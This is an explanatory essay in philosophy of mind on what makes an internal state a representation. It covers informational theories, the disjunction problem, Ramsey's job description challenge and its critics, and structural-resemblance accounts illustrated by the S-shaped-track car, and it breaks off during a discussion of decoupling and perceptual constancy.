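# What makes an internal state a representation: the job description challenge and error detection

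## What it means for an inner state to represent something

A mental representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something else, usually something outside it. Psychologists explain how people plan a route or parse a sentence by supposing that the brain forms such states and computes with them. Neuroscientists say that cells in a rat's hippocampus represent the rat's position, and engineers say that neural networks learn representations. The word's meaning varies among these fields. In *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a collection of papers on representation in neuroscience and AI, Sprevak and Fallon report a "marked lack of agreement" about what the term means and how scientists should use it.

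The most familiar representations, such as maps, sentences and road signs, have readers, and a word gets its meaning from the people who use it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that this explanation doesn't work for thoughts. If "cat" means cats because it makes people think of cats, the thought must get its meaning some other way, or the explanation never ends. Philosophers therefore look for a naturalistic account, which states the conditions under which one thing represents another without mentioning meaning, belief or intention. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, treats such an account as the least that a serious theory of representation must provide.

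### Vehicle and content

The vehicle of a representation is the physical state or structure that does the representing, such as a pattern of neural firing or of activation in an artificial network. Its content is what the representation is about, and this determines when the representation is correct. When a rat's hippocampal cells fire, the firing is the vehicle and a location, such as the far corner of the box, is the content. The firing can cause other cells to fire and eventually legs to move, but the far corner has no such effects inside the skull. This is why Shea finds error puzzling. Whether the firing is correct depends on where the rat is, which seems to make no difference to how one neuron drives the next. Yet a mistake about location explains why the rat sets off the wrong way and misses its food.

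*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) names two separate questions, the status question and the content question. The status question is what makes a state a representation at all. Many cognitive scientists will call a hippocampal map a representation, but very few would say so of a neuron's colour or the state of a single ion channel, and a theory should give a principled reason for the difference. The content question is what a state represents, given that it represents something. For example, why is the activity of those hippocampal cells about places rather than days of the week?

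Philosophers have focused mostly on content. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) thinks this has left the status question neglected. His "job description challenge" is to explain what a state does in a system that makes it function as a representation. Shea's theory answers the content and status questions together. Even if he is right that a finished theory should do this, it helps to separate the questions when judging a proposal, since it can fail to answer either one.

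### Information as the simplest answer

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Smoke carries information about fire, because finding smoke makes fire more likely. The mathematical theory of communication makes this idea exact with a quantity called mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses in the first of four conditions for representation. For two variables X and Y,

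I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value. If the possible values have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. H(X|Y) is the average surprise about X that remains once you know Y. The mutual information between X and Y is H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose a building has a fire half the time, and its alarm sounds in 90% of the cases with fire and stays silent in 90% of the cases without. Before anyone listens for the alarm, fire and no fire are equally likely, so H(X) is 1 bit. The probability of fire rises to 0.9 if the alarm sounds and falls to 0.1 if it is silent. In both cases the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the alarm carries about 0.53 bits of information about fire. A perfect alarm would carry 1 bit, and an alarm that sounded at random would carry none.

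This measure is attractive because it needs no interpreter. A neuron that fires mostly when a vertical edge is in view carries information about vertical edges whether or not anyone records from it.

But mutual information is symmetric. Calculating it as H(Y) − H(Y|X) also gives 0.53 bits, so the fire carries exactly as much information about the alarm as the alarm does about the fire. Representation is not symmetric. Fodor illustrates this with a barometer, arguing against the closely related idea that a thing represents whatever one can learn from it. One can learn about the barometer from a storm, but the storm does not represent the barometer. Yetman grants that the symmetry would be a problem if representing only meant carrying information, but relies on the other three conditions, which concern how a system uses the information, to avoid that problem.

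Almost everything also correlates with almost everything else to some degree, and so carries information about it. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Picking out the strongest correlation doesn't help identify what a state represents. As Shea notes, a neural state usually correlates most strongly with other neural states, its immediate causes and effects, while an animal's survival may depend on a weak sign that a predator is near.

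The number of rings in a tree stump carries information about the tree's age. A forester can use that information, but nothing in the tree does. Martínez concludes that the rings represent nothing to the tree itself, and Fodor allows them to represent only "at a remove", by way of an observer's interests. The content question seems to have an easy answer here (the tree's age), but for the tree, the answer to the status question is no.

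The most serious difficulty is error. Smoke means fire, and a certain kind of spot means measles, in a sense that philosophers call natural meaning. The encyclopedia entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content* stresses that natural meaning cannot be false. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well, and thoughts also keep their meaning when they are false.

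The philosopher Fred Dretske built the best-known informational theory in 1981. On his definition, as set out in Cohen's *Information and Content*, a signal carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the signal, is 1. A state that gets its content this way can occur only when its content is true. Mutual information is a looser notion that allows the alarm to sound without a fire, but it gives no reason to call that a mistake. In Fodor's words, "there is no sense to the notion of a miscorrelation". An alarm with its wires crossed, so that it is right only 10% of the time, has the same 0.53 bits of mutual information as the good alarm. The measure doesn't distinguish between them, because calling an alarm "right" depends on knowing what fire alarms are for.

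### The disjunction problem

Fodor showed in 1984 why defenders of the simple view cannot explain error by saying that a state represents its usual cause and is wrong when something else triggers it. An example from his later work became the standard illustration of the argument. Someone looks across a field on a dark night and mistakes a cow for a horse. If we call this person's inner state HORSE, everyone wants to say that HORSE means *horse* and that in this case it is false.

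An account of content based on causes must explain why HORSE means *horse*, when cows on dark nights also cause it. Suppose that horses cause ninety-five of every hundred occurrences and badly lit cows cause the other five. HORSE is then correct ninety-five times as a sign of horses, but every time as a sign of *a horse or a cow on a dark night*. If content follows the best correlation, HORSE means this disjunction, and it is true even when a cow causes it. Any other mistake can be eliminated the same way, by adding its cause to the disjunction. Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, says that a redescription of the content always "upstages" the misrepresentation. A state misrepresents when it is wrong about its object, and the redescription replaces it with a state that is right about a different object.

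Dretske tried to block the redescription by tying content to a learning period. While a pupil is learning HORSE, a teacher makes sure that only horses set it off. The content is fixed by the end of the lessons, and anything else that triggers the state afterwards triggers it falsely. Fodor answers that if a cow had turned up in the dark during the lessons, it would have set off HORSE too, so the training had already linked the state to horses-or-dark-cows. Replying that the teacher would have corrected the pupil makes the content of HORSE depend on the teacher's intentions, which themselves have content that needs explaining. Cohen also relays the objection that a child can learn "aardvark" entirely from pictures and still mean the animal by it.

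Another repair appeals to normal conditions. On this view, HORSE means whatever sets it off in good light, at a sensible distance, with nothing in the way. Fodor compares two objects to show what this assumes. The column in a thermometer responds to air temperature provided that there is a vacuum in the tube, and no one doubts that it registers the temperature and that the vacuum is a background condition. The width of a coin in a pocket responds to both the air temperature and the temperature of the owner's body, and nothing seems to settle which of these it "really" registers and which is the background. The difference is that a thermometer is *for* measuring temperature, while the coin's width is not for measuring anything. The thermometer's purpose comes from the people who make it, so a naturalistic theory cannot use it as it stands. But the role purpose plays here explains why so many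 philosophers have turned to biological function as a source of standards that don't depend on anyone's intentions.

Fodor's own later solution does not appeal to purposes. Cows on dark nights trigger HORSE by looking like horses, so they trigger it only because horses do. Horses do not depend on cows in the same way, since a person who learned to tell the two apart would still respond to horses. The link with horses is therefore the basic one and fixes the content. Cummins, whose own example uses mice and shrews, objects that this asymmetry depends on how one imagines each link breaking. If horse-like looks stopped triggering the state, both links would break, but if only one of the animals changed its looks, the other's link would survive. To get Fodor's result, one must break the horse link in the first way and the cow link in the second. Cummins admits to having no decisive argument against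 stipulating this, but doubts that a theory that needs this stipulation still explains anything, and that doubt seems fair. According to *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, no approach has won general agreement.

A related problem concerns distance. The horse affects the brain state through a pattern of light and an image on the retina, and each of these correlates with the state at least as well as the horse does. A theory has to explain why the state is about the horse rather than the light or the image. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober use "the hard problem" to mean solving both problems with a single theory that uses only causes and probabilities.

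### Being wrong, and noticing it

Philosophers came to treat misrepresentation as a test that any theory of content must pass; Cohen and Martínez both list it among the basic requirements. The reason is more than respect for the ordinary idea that people make mistakes. Scientists bring in representations to explain behaviour, and Shea observes that misrepresentation explains how behaviour fails. A man who is wrong about the time by fifteen minutes reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left, and what he got wrong accounts for how late he was. If HORSE meant *horse or cow on a dark night*, then someone who carried a saddle out to the cow would be acting on a perfectly true belief, and the wasted trip would be a mystery. (The connection is not strict. Yetman points out that a person can get lost with an accurate map by holding it the wrong way round.)

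A state can be false, however, without anyone noticing. In the dark field, HORSE is false from the moment the cow triggers it, because the state means horse and the animal is a cow. A farmer who knows the herd may see the mistake at once, while the person who made it may never find out. Or the person may walk closer, hear the animal moo, and conclude that it is not a horse. Only in this last case has the system that holds the state, here the person, registered the error itself. An error that a system can register in this way, without relying on an observer, is a system-detectable error.

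An error may go unnoticed. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, takes seriously the possibility that objects have no colours. If they have none, colour experience is wrong in the same way every time, so comparing one glance with the next would not reveal the error. People can also think they have noticed an error when there is none. If a cow hidden behind a real horse mooed, someone looking at the horse would abandon the true belief that it is a horse.

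Evidence that an internal state is wrong does not settle whether the system can detect the error. An experimenter might compare a rat's hippocampal activity with a film of the rat and find that the cells indicate one corner while the rat sits in another. If the cells represent location, this shows that the state is wrong, but not that anything in the rat registers the mismatch. Most theories of content require only that error be possible. The philosopher Mark Bickhard also requires that the system itself be able to detect it.

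Philosophers have proposed several things a state might need, beyond carrying information, to count as a representation. It might have to work as an internal map, have a biological or learned function, or belong to a system that can detect when the state is wrong. A more deflationary answer is that a state represents only in the sense that it is useful to describe it that way. Ramsey's challenge, to say what the state does that makes it a representation, applies to all of these answers.

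## The job description challenge

Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* defends the idea of inner representation for classical computational theories of cognition, which hold that the mind works by manipulating symbols, much as a digital computer does. It rejects the idea for most other theories, a group that includes many in neuroscience and connectionism. Connectionists model the mind as networks of simple units that pass activity to one another through connections whose strengths change with learning. As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, Ramsey watched researchers develop such networks and asked them how the units inside served as representations. They usually shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?", which his book treats as a real question.

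### Representing as a job

*Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of Ramsey (2007), begins with everyday things that represent, such as maps, road signs and thermometers. They represent because of how people use them, just as a hammer or a doorstop is what it is because of how people use it. Driftwood on an empty beach may happen to lie in the pattern of a route to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. Ramsey finds the same idea in the philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that a sign needs an interpreter as well as an object.

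If representing is a job, a theorist who posits inner representations has to explain how those representations do it. Ramsey imagines a biologist who claims to have found a pump. When colleagues ask how it pumps, the biologist answers only that it absorbs a certain chemical. That answer describes a sponge, since a pump has to move material from one place to another.

A theory of content does not meet the job description challenge, because it explains what a state represents without explaining why the state is a representation at all. For example, a compass needle represents magnetic north because its position depends on where magnetic north is. Someone could understand that dependence perfectly without knowing that people use compasses to find their way, and that use is why the needle is a representation.

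Ramsey admits that the compass is a poor model of the mind in one respect, because there is no traveller inside the head. If a theorist posited an inner reader who understands the signs, that reader would need representations of its own, which would also have to be explained. A theory of cognition must therefore describe, in causal or computational terms, a kind of use that doesn't require a mind. Ramsey also requires that a representation have content that is "in some way pertinent to how it is used", and most of his later argument depends on this condition.

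### Staying close to the ordinary notion

Ramsey does not define representation, because he expects any neat definition to fail. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed in 1980 that X designates Y, relative to a process P, if P's behaviour depends on Y when P takes X as input. Ramsey applies Newell's definition to drinking a beer. Digestion takes the beer as input, and what it does depends on what the drinker has already eaten, so by that definition the beer designates the earlier meal. He thinks the ordinary concept of representation, like that of a game, covers a cluster of cases with no common essence. So instead of defining it, he describes in detail what a state does in a system and asks whether we would recognise this as representing, which he grants is a judgement call.

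Scientists often give everyday words technical meanings, so it isn't obvious why they should care about the ordinary concept of representation. The psychologist Herbert Roitblat defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes, and concluded that its existence was hardly worth disputing. Ramsey answers with a "representational theory of disease", on which representations cause most illnesses, but "representations" just means viruses and bacteria. The germs explain the illnesses by infecting people, and the idea of representation adds nothing to the explanation. In a 1997 paper Ramsey had asked only whether a posit did explanatory work, but he came to think he should have asked whether it did that work as a representation.

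Calling an internal state a "representation" also assumes, among other things, that misrepresentation can explain why behaviour fails. That explanation works only if the state is enough like an ordinary representation that it can be wrong.

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls this demand the "Pre-Theoretic Constraint", and adds a "Goldilocks Constraint" to cover Ramsey's warning that an account can be too strong or too weak. An account is too strong, in Ramsey's sense, if it leaves the use of representations unexplained, for example by relying on an inner interpreter, and too weak if it implies that representation occurs everywhere. Ramsey worries more about weakness. He asks readers to imagine a purely mechanical theory of some mental capacity. Such a theory would presumably include internal states that respond to particular inputs, and on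 one popular conception those states would represent the inputs, making the theory representational after all. If even this theory counts as representational, it is hard to think of one that wouldn't, and the claim that the mind uses representations is no longer an interesting discovery.

### The four notions

Ramsey groups uses of the term "representation" by the reason scientists give for applying it to a state. He finds four reasons and accepts two.

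Input-output representation belongs to the classical theory. A computation turns representations into other representations, as a calculator turns numerals into another numeral. Classical theorists explain a complicated computation by breaking it into simpler ones, which also need representations to work on. Suppose a machine multiplies 4 by 3 by adding up three 4s. One of its parts counts as an adder only if its input and output states stand for numbers. Explaining the multiplication this way therefore requires treating states inside the machine as representations, and Ramsey thinks this requirement is a good reason to treat them as such.

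He also accepts structural representation, which he finds in classical theories too. A system with this kind of representation solves a problem about the world by working on an internal model of it. For example, a program might hold a family tree and trace the links to find that two people are cousins. If the parts of the tree did not stand for family members, we could not explain why tracing the links gave correct answers about the family.

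According to the receptor notion, which is common in neuroscience and connectionism, a state represents a condition because the condition reliably triggers it. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, notes that neuroscientists often call such a state a detector. The standard examples are cells in the primary visual cortex (the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes) that fire when an edge at a particular angle is in view. Others are the cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies and the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap. Ramsey argues that being a detector does not in itself make a state a representation.

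Tacit representation is the loosest of the four. Researchers who use it say that a trained network's connections as a whole encode its know-how, because all of them together produce the right outputs. They do not match particular states with particular things represented. Ramsey objects that this confuses representing with having a disposition. The connections dispose the network to respond in certain ways, much as a spring's shape disposes it to bounce back without representing bouncing.

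### The case against detectors

The receptor notion matters most to Ramsey's argument because so many theories rely on it. He argues against it largely with examples of things that respond reliably to some condition but plainly don't represent it. Iron rusts when exposed to water and oxygen. The immune system reacts consistently to infections, but we would not say that its job is to represent them. If reliable response were enough for representation, Ramsey thinks, the claim that cognition involves representation would amount only to what he calls a "remarkably boring thesis", that some states in the mind have specific triggers.

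Ramsey's best-known example, the firing pin of a gun, would meet even an added condition that a detector must be in the system because of what it responds to. Dretske's later theory includes a condition of this kind. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement discharges the round. Gunmakers put it there because it links the two so reliably. Yet the pin doesn't seem to represent anything, and neither does a spark plug, which similarly connects a car's accelerator pedal with its drive shaft.

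Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, discusses another of Ramsey's cases, in which a man plants a tree to shade his yard. The man exploits a lawful dependence between tree and shade, but he doesn't use it as a source of information. A brain might use its detectors in the same way.

Ramsey concludes from these cases that once we know the trigger moves the pin and the pin discharges the round, it adds nothing to say that the pin represents the trigger. He thinks a cell that detects edges is likewise a causal relay. An edge makes the cell fire, the cell makes other cells fire, and we could drop all talk of content without losing any part of the explanation.

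The examples show convincingly that a thing can respond reliably to a condition, even by design, without representing it. Extending this conclusion from the firing pin to cells in the visual cortex is less justified, because those cells might do something more than a firing pin does.

If Ramsey is right about both, much of connectionism and neuroscience is representational in name only. He compares the word "representation" to the solid celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the spheres kept the stars in formation as they circled the earth. Copernicus made the earth turn and the stars stand still, so nothing needed to hold the stars together, yet he kept the spheres, and Kepler kept them in a more abstract form. The newer theories of the mind could still be true, but they would be closer to behaviourism than their defenders think, since some behaviourists, such as Clark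 Hull, also posited inner states between stimulus and response. They would also threaten the ordinary view of the mind, because beliefs are representations, and a mind without representations would have no beliefs.

### Detectors as parts of a larger model

Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, agrees that the firing pin is a serious problem for theories like Dretske's, but does not think it supports Ramsey's verdict on neuroscience. He objects to the line Ramsey draws between classical theories and the rest. Ramsey accepts inner models because we need them to explain success. A system that reasons about a model gets things right in the world because parts of the model stand for parts of the world. Sprevak argues that neuroscientists and connectionists give the same kind of explanation. When a person correctly judges where an object's edges are, a neuroscientist takes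 activity in the visual cortex to stand for those edges. This explains, without requiring classical symbols, why the conclusions the brain draws from that activity are true of the object.

Sprevak also uses Ramsey's distinction between content and job to argue against him. A cell may get its content from a reliable link to edges, as the compass needle does from its link to magnetic north, and get its job from its place in a larger model that the brain uses in dealing with the world. Ramsey has shown that the link alone does not make the cell a representation, but this doesn't rule out that a cell with such a link could also do the job.

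This objection succeeds against any argument that moves directly from "it is a detector" to "it does not represent". It does not show that the cell in the visual cortex is more than a relay, because the reliable movement of a gun's firing pin also explains the gun's success in firing when its owner wants it to. Sprevak's reply depends on the brain's reasoning with the activity of its detectors, and Ramsey can ask what distinguishes reasoning from a longer chain of relays. Answering him would require looking at how a particular model or brain area uses the activity.

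The divide can also be challenged from the classical side. We took the multiplying machine's inner states to stand for numbers because we had already described the machine as multiplying, and people give it that task and read its answers. Without those people, the states may not stand for numbers, just as the driftwood is not a map. If inner symbols represent things only for an outside user, classical theories fail Ramsey's test too, and the newer theories are not a move away from representation. Ramsey replies that a mechanical system can use a model without anyone to interpret it, and he tries to show this with imaginary cars steering round an S-shaped track. His favourable verdict on classical theories depends on that reply.

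### Whether science must respect the ordinary notion

Rupert denies that scientific representations must resemble ordinary ones as closely as Ramsey wants. Scientists do not usually let everyday descriptions settle what their terms refer to. They posit a property, specify how it works and test whether models that use it account for the data. On this view, a theory of content can omit something people associate with meaning, as long as the omission does not make the models worse. Rupert also disputes the claim that philosophers neglected the job description. He argues that Dretske, Millikan, Cummins and others all said something about what representations do, but too vaguely to satisfy Ramsey.

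Rupert holds that a theorist can't just stipulate that some arbitrary state is a mental representation. This rules out the representational theory of disease, since viruses have nothing in common with representations. He admits he has no precise rule for when a scientific notion has moved too far from the everyday one to keep its name. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because both philosophers require some overlap with the ordinary notion, and Rupert is willing to let the required amount depend on how the science progresses.

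His own proposal sets three conditions for a detector to be a mental representation.

- It belongs to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour.
- It helps to guide that behaviour partly through abilities like those of a representation, for example by making a special contribution to behaviour towards the very thing it tracks.
- Its role depends on kinds of processing that are distinctive of cognition. One of his examples is backpropagation, a learning procedure that adjusts each connection in a network according to its share in an error.

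Rupert imagines a unit in someone's brain whose activity correlates with the presence of an acquaintance, John. The unit helps to produce behaviour directed at John, such as saying "Hi, John" or handing him something he had asked to borrow. If the person greets a stranger, Tom, with "Hi, John", the same unit helps to explain the mistake. Rupert rejects the view that the unit has the disjunctive content John-or-Tom. He compares assigning that content to overfitting a statistical curve, because it would describe past greetings well but predict new ones badly.

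Ramsey objected that theories of this sort build representation out of relations that occur throughout nature. Rupert replies that by this reasoning almost every science would lose its subject matter. Electrostatic forces play a part in DNA transcription and in countless processes unrelated to life, but no one concludes that nucleic acids have no distinctive role in biology. Ramsey responded, in a personal communication that Rupert reports, that a detector in a brain plays the same role as a relay in a system that represents nothing, since both just pass an effect along.

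Rupert thinks the comparison with a firing pin is wrong about brains. Cells that respond to edges contribute to a long process that produces, for instance, the sight of a table. The person can then put a coffee cup on the table or use it to bar the door against intruders. Unlike a firing pin, which does only one thing, the cells have no single fixed effect on behaviour. This real difference is the strongest reason offered for not treating the two alike.

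It is less clear that the three conditions answer Ramsey's question. The firing pin also responds to something and contributes to an outcome because of that response. The conditions exclude it mainly because a gun is not an intelligent system and doesn't process anything in a distinctively cognitive way. These last two requirements may explain what makes a state *mental*, but Ramsey asked what makes it a *representation*. Rupert takes no position on representation in general, and says that his proposal is compatible with representations being everywhere in nature, or with the general category not being a real kind.

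### Detectors in organisms

In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi starts from how scientists use the word "representation". They don't say that a firing pin represents a pulled trigger, so they must require more than a reliable cause. Akagi concludes that Ramsey has left out part of their criterion, and suggests that scientists ascribe representations only to systems they construe as organisms. Construing a system as an organism means attributing goals and behaviour to it, and believing that mechanisms inside it produce the behaviour and that the behaviour promotes the goals. On this account, a state of such a mechanism represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it.

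Frogs fit this description easily and guns hardly at all. Akagi's borderline case is Herbert, a robot that engineers at MIT built in the 1980s to wander around a laboratory collecting soda cans. People who accept that Herbert has the goal of collecting cans will also accept that it represents them, while those who think that only its designers had goals will hesitate. The proposal also gives scientists a way to avoid the disjunction problem. A frog's cells respond to small pellets as well as flies, but only flies are useful to a hungry frog, so scientists say that the cells represent flies.

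On this account, the word "representation" has a modest use. A cell in the visual cortex responds to edges and also consumes glucose. When scientists say that the cell represents edges, they identify its response to edges as the activity that helps the animal pursue its goals.

Akagi's account describes scientific usage better than the bare receptor notion does, and it doesn't attribute absurd beliefs about guns to scientists. But it doesn't show that the usage is justified. Its conditions are for *ascribing* representations, and Akagi leaves open what distinguishes states that really represent from states that do not. The conditions are also permissive within an organism. A nerve cell that carries the signal from a knee tap to the leg muscles responds reliably to taps and helps to produce behaviour, so it seems to qualify. Akagi accepts that some causal relays will count as representations.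 Ramsey's complaint was that scientists apply the word "representation" to relays, so he could agree with much of this account and still make that complaint.

### A causal role without content

Ramsey's requirement that content be relevant to use also raises a problem for functionalists, although they might seem to have met the challenge already, since Ramsey himself says that representing is a functional matter. Functionalists hold that a state's causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, makes it the mental state it is. Some explain content in the same way, by a state's role among other states.

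One of his examples is the belief that the stove is on. Seeing the dial causes the belief, which then causes worry about the gas bill and a hand movement that turns the stove off. In principle, a neuroscientist could trace all these causes and effects through the nervous system, and so specify the belief's causal role completely, without mentioning that the belief is about the stove. A full account of the role therefore does not show that the content matters to it. Rupert illustrates the difficulty with an example of Dretske's, in which the sound of an opera singer's words may break a glass, but their meaning may have nothing to do with the breaking.

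For Ramsey, the question is whether describing a state as a representation has some explanatory benefit. He does not conclude that representations are dispensable whenever a physical description is available. We can describe any living thing molecule by molecule without biological terms, and this is no argument against biology. He also thinks it isn't enough that a representational description is possible, because we can describe even a rock as believing that it ought to sit still.

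But Ramsey deliberately leaves open what it takes for content to be relevant. In Sprevak's reconstruction, content must be relevant either to how the system works or to our best explanation of how it works. If content itself must help cause what the system does, classical symbols seem to fail along with detectors, because a computer responds to the physical form of its symbols and would respond in the same way if they meant something else. If content only has to help explain why the system succeeds, classical symbols pass, but a cell in the visual cortex might pass too. To accept the symbols and reject the cells, Ramsey has to show that content explains success for the symbols but not for the cells. The firing pin example doesn't show this, because a firing pin is neither a classical symbol nor a cell in the visual cortex.

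Ramsey mentions a weaker position, adopted by many philosophers, on which the contents of beliefs do not do the causing, but the causes and effects are arranged so that they make sense given the contents. For example, believing P, and believing that if P then Q, causes a person to believe Q. A functionalist can point out that this arrangement is much more special than anything in a gun. But it concerns only the relations among inner states, and does not explain their connection with stoves or edges.

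In *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge?*, Klein and Clutton call the two sides of this problem esoteric semantics, which concerns the relation between a representation and the world, and exoteric semantics, which concerns what representations mean within a computational framework. Suppose a program in a car park stores a number, adds one when a sensor registers a car coming in, subtracts one when a car leaves, and lights a "full" sign at 200. As a matter of exoteric semantics, the stored state stands for a number because the program's instructions add to it and compare it with 200. This would be so even if nobody had connected the sensors. Whether the stored number matches the number of cars in the building is a matter of esoteric semantics.

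Klein and Clutton argue that there are three ways of looking to cognitive science for an answer to Ramsey's challenge, and that two of them make it trivial, meaning answerable but uninteresting. The car park example suggests how this could happen. If we ask only whether the stored state has a meaning within the program, the rules of the programming language guarantee that it does. If we ask only whether it has some regular relation to the cars, it does, but so does the wear on the entrance barrier. Klein and Clutton think the recent literature has concentrated on the trivial readings of the challenge.

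They prefer to read the challenge as being about how the two kinds of semantics interact. In the car park, the program's arithmetic gives correct results about cars because the stored number tracks how many there are. If one car enters without triggering the sensor, the count will be one too low and the sign will come on one car late. To explain why the sign is late, we need to know both what the stored number means in the program and how it relates to the building.

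On this reading, the challenge has to be answered case by case, and Klein and Clutton hold that some of the cases they review meet it. This conflicts with Ramsey's practice of judging a whole class of theories by the notion of representation they use. Ward points out that Ramsey also expects all representations to share one functional role, although Ramsey calls representation a cluster concept. If the answer depends on the case, knowing that a cell is a detector does not settle whether it represents anything, because another cell with the same trigger might feed into a different process.

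## Representations as internal maps

Ramsey accepts structural representation, and many philosophers now think it best answers the job description challenge. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* quotes a 2018 remark about "an emerging consensus" in its favour. The argument starts from ordinary maps. A map of Europe helps a traveller get from Paris to Berlin because the distances and connections between its dots match those between the cities. If something in a brain helped an animal get home for the same reason, it would be doing a job that everyone recognises as representing. The map's content is also relevant to its use, as Ramsey requires, since a map that shows the roads wrongly sends its reader the wrong way.

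### What it takes for structures to match

A map of a forest shares a pattern of relations with the forest, though it is neither green nor leafy. Gładziejewski's *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (2015) adopts Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie's 2004 definition of this structural resemblance. One system structurally resembles another if at least some of its objects and relations map one-to-one onto objects and relations in the other, so that whenever a mapped relation holds among mapped objects in the first system, the corresponding relation holds among the corresponding objects in the second.

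Suppose V contains three brain cells, a, b and c, and O contains a nest, a stream and a feeding site, which lie along a path in that order. Let a correspond to the nest, b to the stream and c to the feeding site, and let the relation "has a strong connection to" correspond to "is next to". If a has a strong connection to b, and b to c, the cells resemble the places, because the nest is next to the stream and the stream is next to the feeding site. If a also has a strong connection to c, the resemblance fails, because the nest is not next to the feeding site.

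A rat's hippocampus seems to match its surroundings in roughly this way. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and this relation between cells matches the distance between places. Artiga points out that neighbouring cells do not stand for neighbouring places, so the physical arrangement of the cells does not form a picture of the box.

The words "at least some" are needed because a useful map leaves out most of the land, but they also make resemblance very easy to find. The three cells match Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday just as well as the nest, the stream and the feeding site. In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) recalls two further objections that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous. Everything resembles itself, but a map does not represent itself. And if a map resembles a city, the city also resembles the map, but the city does not represent the map.

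So a theory needs some way to pick out the one resemblance that matters. Ramsey sometimes picks it out by the question scientists are asking. If they are trying to explain how a rat gets home, then the map they posit is a map of the rat's surroundings. Morgan objects that on this view rats' inner maps had no definite content until scientists studied them. Looking at how the rat uses the map is more promising.

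### The car on the S-shaped track

Ramsey borrows Cummins's example of an imaginary car that has to get through an S-shaped track without hitting the walls. The builder cuts an S-shaped groove inside the car and fits a rudder into it. As the car moves forward, the rudder moves along the groove, and each change in the rudder's direction turns the steering wheel, which turns the front wheels. If the groove has the same shape as the track, the car turns left where the track bends left.

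Gładziejewski uses the car to show how a representation can have a user without an inner reader. The groove is the representational vehicle, and the track is the object it represents. The steering wheel is the consumer, a term Gładziejewski borrows from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, and the rudder connects it to the groove. A consumer is a part of the mechanism whose success depends on conditions outside the mechanism. It has causal contact with the vehicle but not with those conditions, and it works properly only if the vehicle resembles them. The steering wheel has to turn in a way that suits the track, and only the groove determines how it turns.

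Suppose the builder recuts the groove so that the second bend comes too soon. The car turns early and hits a wall. It also crashes if the builder straightens the track but leaves the groove alone. But if the builder makes the same change to both, the car gets through. Its success depends on the match between groove and track, so we can't tell from the groove alone whether the car will crash. In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue from cases like this that structural similarity is causally relevant to success. This is an advance on Dretske's example of the opera singer and the broken glass, because the groove's shape both pushes the rudder and determines whether the groove represents the track accurately.

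The groove can be wrong, too. If a car with a groove of some other shape enters the S-shaped track, it crashes. Gładziejewski distinguishes the track the car is on from the track its groove would steer it through safely. The groove's content is the second track, so the groove misrepresents when the two differ. With HORSE and the cow, one could always remove the error by redescribing the content. That doesn't work here, because calling the groove right about some other track doesn't change which track the car is on.

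### Why a key does not represent a lock

Gładziejewski's first condition is that a vehicle must structurally resemble its object and must need this resemblance to work. The second is that the vehicle must guide action through a consumer. Cases like keys make a third condition necessary. A key opens a door only if its shape matches the lock's, so its success also depends on a structural match, but nobody thinks a key represents a lock.

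A traveller can plan a route on a map before leaving home, whereas a key works only by touching the lock. Gładziejewski therefore requires a representation to be at least weakly decouplable, meaning that it can guide action while neither it nor its consumer has any causal connection with the object it represents. A representation is strongly decouplable if it can do this while the whole system has no causal connection with the object.

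Gładziejewski uses the car as an example of weak decouplability because the car is always on the track, but the track doesn't act on the groove or the steering wheel. Morgan denies that the groove can work offline in any sense, because the car's motion drives the rudder along it. Both are partly right, because the road under the wheels affects how far the rudder has travelled, but the bends in the track don't affect the groove or the steering. The groove is therefore decoupled from the shape of the track, which it stands for, but not from the track altogether.

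Gładziejewski illustrates the strong form by giving the first car a miniature car and a set of miniature tracks and grooves. Before setting off, the large car can try several grooves on a small S-shaped track and select the one that works. Rats may do something similar. Before a rat runs along a path, the cells that would fire on the way sometimes fire in the same order. Artiga follows Shea in supposing that this helps the rat choose the shortest route, because a shorter route has a shorter sequence. If that is right, the rat uses the match between cells and places before it reaches those places.

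The fourth condition, which Gładziejewski takes from Bickhard, is that the system can detect the representation's errors. For Gładziejewski, anything that meets all four conditions is enough like a map to count as a representation. Other things might count for other reasons, so the four conditions are not meant as a definition.

### Decoupled from what?

Philosophers use the word "decoupling" for several ideas, which Ward sorts by what must be separable from what. Orlandi, in a 2014 book about vision, describes representations as "performance-guiding states that can occur in the absence of what they represent". For example, you can think about a bagel when there is no bagel in the room. The requirement that a state can occur without its object is easy to meet on its own, since even a faulty smoke alarm goes off without smoke. Orlandi also requires the state to guide performance and to be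 independent of its usual causes in the stimulus. Gładziejewski's condition is that a state can do its job while out of contact with its object. This excludes the faulty alarm for a different reason, since an alarm that rings without smoke is not doing its job.

The philosopher Tyler Burge emphasises perceptual constancy, the capacity to perceive something as the same while the stimulation it causes changes. As a friend walks away, the image on your retina shrinks, but your friend does not seem to get smaller. Burge thinks such capacities separate perception, which represents, from merely registering what happens at the sense organs.

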